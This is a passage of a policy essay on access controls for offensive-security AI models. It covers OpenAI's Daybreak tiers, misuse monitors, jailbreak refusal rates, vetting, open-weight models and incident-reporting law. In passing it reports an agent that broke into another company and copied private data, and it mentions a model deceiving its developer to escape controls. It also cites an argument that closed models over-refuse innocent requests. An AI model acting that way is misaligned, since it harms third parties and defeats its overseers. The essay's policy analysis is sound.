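OpenAI's description of Daybreak includes restrictions on approved use but no list of approved networks. OpenAI advises customers to define which systems and actions are authorised, enforce those limits with the permission settings in Codex, its coding agent, and keep security work away from sensitive production systems and the open internet. This is sound advice for someone studying a flaw in a laboratory, but it gives the least help to people doing the riskiest permitted work. The water company's testers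 can't follow it because they have been hired to attack production systems.

While the firm works, OpenAI monitors for misuse and for unauthorised acts by the model. With Astra, a monitor that detects a possible problem in ChatGPT or Codex may pause the task and prompt the user to review it. If the task is running through the programming interface that companies build into their own software, it stops. OpenAI acknowledges that this will sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including defensive work. A tester would want to know in advance what happens if an exploit stops halfway through on a live server.

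OpenAI's description includes no procedure for withdrawing access. The company can withdraw it, since the models run on its computers, and it already makes Astra refuse a wider range of requests from accounts it considers high-risk. But the firm can't tell from the published terms what would make it lose access, how quickly, or whether it could appeal. A penetration test has an end date in its contract, so one simple rule would be to end Red access with the job and restore it with the next contract.

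TechRepublic's *OpenAI Commits $1B to Put Daybreak AI in Defenders’ Hands* reports that OpenAI provides Daybreak's red-teaming model as a managed service, an additional safeguard against misuse. The provider of a managed service normally operates the tool, so customers receive the findings without being free to choose the model's targets.

### Restricting the whole model

Under Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected partners. OpenAI instead releases its strongest general models widely and restricts access to the permissive versions. When Astra came out in September, everyone could use it, but at first only a small group of testers could use it for advanced security work. Daybreak Blue members were to get that access later.

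Anthropic gives its model only to a chosen group, so it doesn't depend on refusals to stop misuse by the public. This also keeps the model from hospitals, translators and everyone else outside the group, including other defenders. OpenAI's approach does depend on refusals. In OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for Sol. Filters and account checks have to catch the 8.5% that Astra didn't refuse.

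Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra* discusses Glasswing and Daybreak alongside Google's vetted access to a model called Flash Cyber. It notes that the frontier capability companies can buy off the shelf is now deliberately kept a step behind what the laboratories know their models can do. This gap is uncomfortable for customers outside these programmes, but it also provides the head start that Mosk's study found useful to defenders under Glasswing.

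### Does vetting favour large firms?

According to Axios, the partners OpenAI named in August included Accenture, IBM, CrowdStrike, Cisco and Palo Alto Networks. CyberScoop's *OpenAI says Daybreak will expand to offer specialized cyber services* counted 16 major security vendors. Such companies have lawyers to read attestations and staff to manage security keys, but a volunteer who maintains widely used open-source software has neither, and may be the only person able to fix it.

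OpenAI replies that the programme has grown well beyond those names, to thousands of defenders in 2,000 approved organisations. After attacks on American water systems, it offered the affected states and utilities up to $1 million in free use of its models, plus Daybreak access and technical help. Teams used this to review code, write patches and confirm that the patches worked while water service continued. TechRepublic reports a $1 billion commitment to the wider programme, which is open to local governments, non-profits, open-source maintainers and others.

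This answers much of the objection for Daybreak Blue. It is less clear whether it does for Red, because the figure of 2,000 doesn't separate the two levels or give the size of the organisations. The water company may not need an account, since it can hire a partner and would then get the model's help at the partner's price. Cyber Daily lists NCC Group and SpecterOps, which both carry out penetration tests, among the companies with access.

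### Does admission control what happens next?

In *The waitlist is not the control*, Kale (2026) argues that a company isn't ready to use the technology just because a vendor has admitted it. A vetted firm can still have a careless employee. OpenAI's partner programme also lets approved companies build its cyber models into their own products and services, so an organisation that OpenAI has never checked may direct what the models do.

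Monitoring is the main safeguard against misuse, and it will catch a user who asks for ransomware. It is much weaker against someone who runs a normal-looking test on a system they have no right to touch, because monitoring can't confirm whether a contract authorizes the test.

Before a cyber model attacks an address, its developer could ask the user to prove control of the target. Certificate authorities already do this before they issue a website's encryption certificate. They ask the applicant to place a code on the site or in its address records, which normally only someone who controls the site can do. The same check would tie permission to a specific target, which identity checks can't do, and would prevent attacks on mistyped addresses and most attacks based on false claims of permission. It would not stop an intruder who had already taken over the site, and it would complicate covert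 tests, because the person who places the code would learn that a test was coming. Equipment without a public address, such as the pump controllers, would need another method.

### The open-weight objection

Someone who can't get access to Daybreak can download a model instead. The strongest figures supporting this objection come from a comparison by Oathout and colleagues, in which the leading open-weight model gave harmful answers to 44% of the 1,849 prompts and every closed frontier model did so for less than 16%. The prompts covered eight kinds of attacker skill and 20 ways of persuading a model to help. A language model judged whether each answer was aimed at attack and specific enough to act on. Oathout and colleagues conclude that when closed models refuse developers' innocent questions, the developers lose help while attackers use other models.

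The true gap may be larger, since anyone with the weights can fine-tune away the remaining refusals. But 44% is the score of the most compliant of the six models, not an average for open-weight models. Each request was a single message, and the judge didn't run the code, so the exploits a model readily wrote might not work.

Access controls can keep criminals from getting attack skills that open models don't have yet, but not routine ones. Refusing to explain a port scanner, which lists the open entry points on a network, achieves nothing. The best open models are some months behind, and a few months can matter a great deal. Sol, OpenAI's main general model in August, never broke into AISI's hardest practice network, but Astra, released in September, did.

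Early access to a model helps defenders only if they use the time to repair their systems. An organisation that repairs its website within weeks of a warning would be ready when an open model caught up, but one that can shut down its pump controllers for repairs only once a year might not have started. Access programmes therefore need to reach slow defenders early, and these are seldom large technology firms.

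### What the law requires

Four sets of rules directly affect a developer of this size. The New York dates and figures come from The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), and the description of the Illinois audit rule comes from *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

| Law | Main duties for a large developer | Starts |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers | January 2026 |
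| New York, RAISE Act | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 72 hours | January 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Similar duties, with annual independent audits from 2028 | January 2027 |
| EU, AI Act | Test the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, protect the model from theft | August 2025 |

California's law requires a large developer's framework to cover how the company secures unreleased model weights and manages catastrophic risk from its own use of its models. The law defines catastrophic risk as the risk that a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, including through a cyberattack that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight.

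None of the four requires government permission before a training run or sets separate duties for models trained to attack. A developer that publishes its framework and follows it may train a model with any level of offensive capability.

The EU rules come closest to covering the training itself. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* reports that OpenAI must revise a model's safety report if later training changes its capabilities, and must consider an update at least every six months for its most capable models. This would require a revised report for a model that had learned to write better exploits, but might not for one like the May version of GPT-5.5-Cyber, whose refusals changed far more than its skill. No comparable rule requires checking whether a model is still honest or still stays within its scope.

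Incident reporting has a similar gap. Most of California's categories of reportable incidents require death, injury or a catastrophe. The exception is when a model deceives its developer to escape controls, in a way that shows a greater risk of catastrophe. An agent that breaks into another company and copies private data, as happened in July, could fall outside every category.

These legal duties also depend on the size of the model and the developer. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets them, relies on thresholds for computing power that its Preparedness Framework doesn't use. California's threshold counts the computing power used to train the original model as well as any later training, so a security fine-tune of a frontier model is covered even if the fine-tuning itself uses little. But the main duties in California and New York apply only to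 developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. In the EU, a company that modifies someone else's model normally takes on a developer's duties only if it uses more than a third of the computing power that went into the original.

The firm that tests the water company would fall below both limits. It could fine-tune an open-weight model on thousands of working exploits without publishing a framework, testing the resulting model or telling anyone. Its contract with the water company could require all three.
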